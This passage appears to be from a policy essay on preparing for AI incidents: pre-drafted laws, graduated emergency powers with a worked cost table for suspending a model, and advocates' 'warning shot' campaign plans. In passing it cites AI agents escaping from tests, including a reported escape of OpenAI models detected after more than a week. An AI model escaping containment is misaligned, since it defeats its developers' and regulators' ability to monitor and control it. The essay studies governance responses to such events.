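Drafting measures in advance makes it more likely that something suitable is ready when legislators are willing to act. But people with a finished proposal may attach it to whatever incident happens next, even if it doesn't fit. The 1938 drug law avoided this problem because Congress added the safety requirement after learning why people had died.

Drafters could prepare several short measures for different causes instead of one large bill. Legislators could then take up rules on isolation and monitoring if an agent escaped from a test, rules on access if criminals misused a public model, or a requirement for independent checks if staff relied too heavily on a system's advice. Each draft would state what investigators must find before it applies. Legislators could still ignore that condition, but their critics could point to it.

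Drafting reforms in advance favours large companies, which can best afford to do it. Publishing the drafts early would give small companies and outside researchers a chance to object before the rush to pass reforms after an incident.

Congress has several AI bills it could revive but has passed none of them. Companies have planned more, at least in writing. California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans that cover their response to critical safety incidents, and the European code of practice asks for similar plans. These plans don't cover what a government should do if a company's response fails.

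### Graduated emergency powers

Officials who can only allow a model or shut it down will sometimes overreact and sometimes fail to act. Graduated powers guard against both. The government might first demand information, then restrict one use, then suspend one model, and only then act against several developers. California took graduated steps with Cruise, making the company halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine in August 2023 and suspending its permits only after an accident that October.

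The earlier example of the banking regulator shows the value of a short suspension. Suspending the agent cost $300 million, too much for a 10 percent chance of preventing $1 billion of damage. Now suppose the suspension lasts 30 days, at $10 million a day, and a reliable test for the flaw takes two days.

| Response | Expected harm prevented | Expected cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | $0 | $0 | $0 |
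| Suspend for 30 days | $100 million | $300 million | −$200 million |
| Suspend for 2 days, and continue only if the test finds the flaw | $100 million | $48 million | $52 million |

The short suspension costs $20 million for certain, plus a 10 percent chance of another $280 million. It is better than waiting if the test takes less than about eight days. The pause in polio vaccinations lasted six days. An unreliable test or a flaw that causes damage slowly would change the result, but the example shows why officials should arrange for rapid testing before they need it.

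An expiry date also counters officials' tendency to keep old restrictions for fear of blame. If an order lapses after two weeks, the official has to justify extending it. A court or an independent panel could review that justification, but this should not delay the first order, because an attack may be under way.

These powers could make suspensions more common by making them easier to order. A government could use a series of small orders to harass a company it dislikes, and each might expire before a court ruled on it. Published criteria and a limit on repeated orders would help. Protecting people who report near misses should come first, because even a brief suspension could discourage disclosure.

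The European Union comes closest to having such powers. The AI Act lets the European Commission request information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, and require its developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. In the United States, the two main House bills would create suspension powers with some safeguards, but neither has passed. Until one passes, an American official who wants to act quickly will probably turn to export controls again.

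### Advocates' plans for a warning shot

Some AI safety advocates are preparing for the next incident. Their plans cover who will explain it to the public, who will brief officials and which measure to ask for, sometimes with separate lists for the first 72 hours, the first week and the first month. They believe people tend to keep believing the first plausible explanation they hear, and they want the public to see an incident as a sign of a wider danger instead of one company's mistake.

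Such plans help advocates press for reform while the public is paying attention. They also respond to an imbalance, since companies have press officers and lobbyists ready to call an incident a minor bug. In Coffee's terms, the advocates are organising a scattered public before a crisis so that it can act during one.

Planners risk settling on an explanation before anyone knows the cause. OpenAI did not find evidence of its models' escape until more than a week after the escape began. Anyone who had explained the incident within 72 hours would have been guessing, and a wrong guess would have made the next warning easier to dismiss. People who have spent months preparing to use a warning shot also have a motive to see one in an ambiguous event. Some planners recognise this and warn against raising false alarms, depending too much on warning shots, or trying to cause one.

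No law or public institution has adopted these plans, and none should, because they are plans for a political campaign. But governments can prepare their own explanations. The American cybersecurity agency CISA held exercises in 2024 in which officials and companies practised responding to an AI security incident, and in 2025 it published a guide to sharing information during such incidents. These were about security, but a similar exercise could cover a model that escapes from a test.

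Advocates could make their plans more credible by publishing them before an incident and listing which events would support their preferred measure and which would not. Companies could likewise list the events that would make them accept a halt to frontier development.
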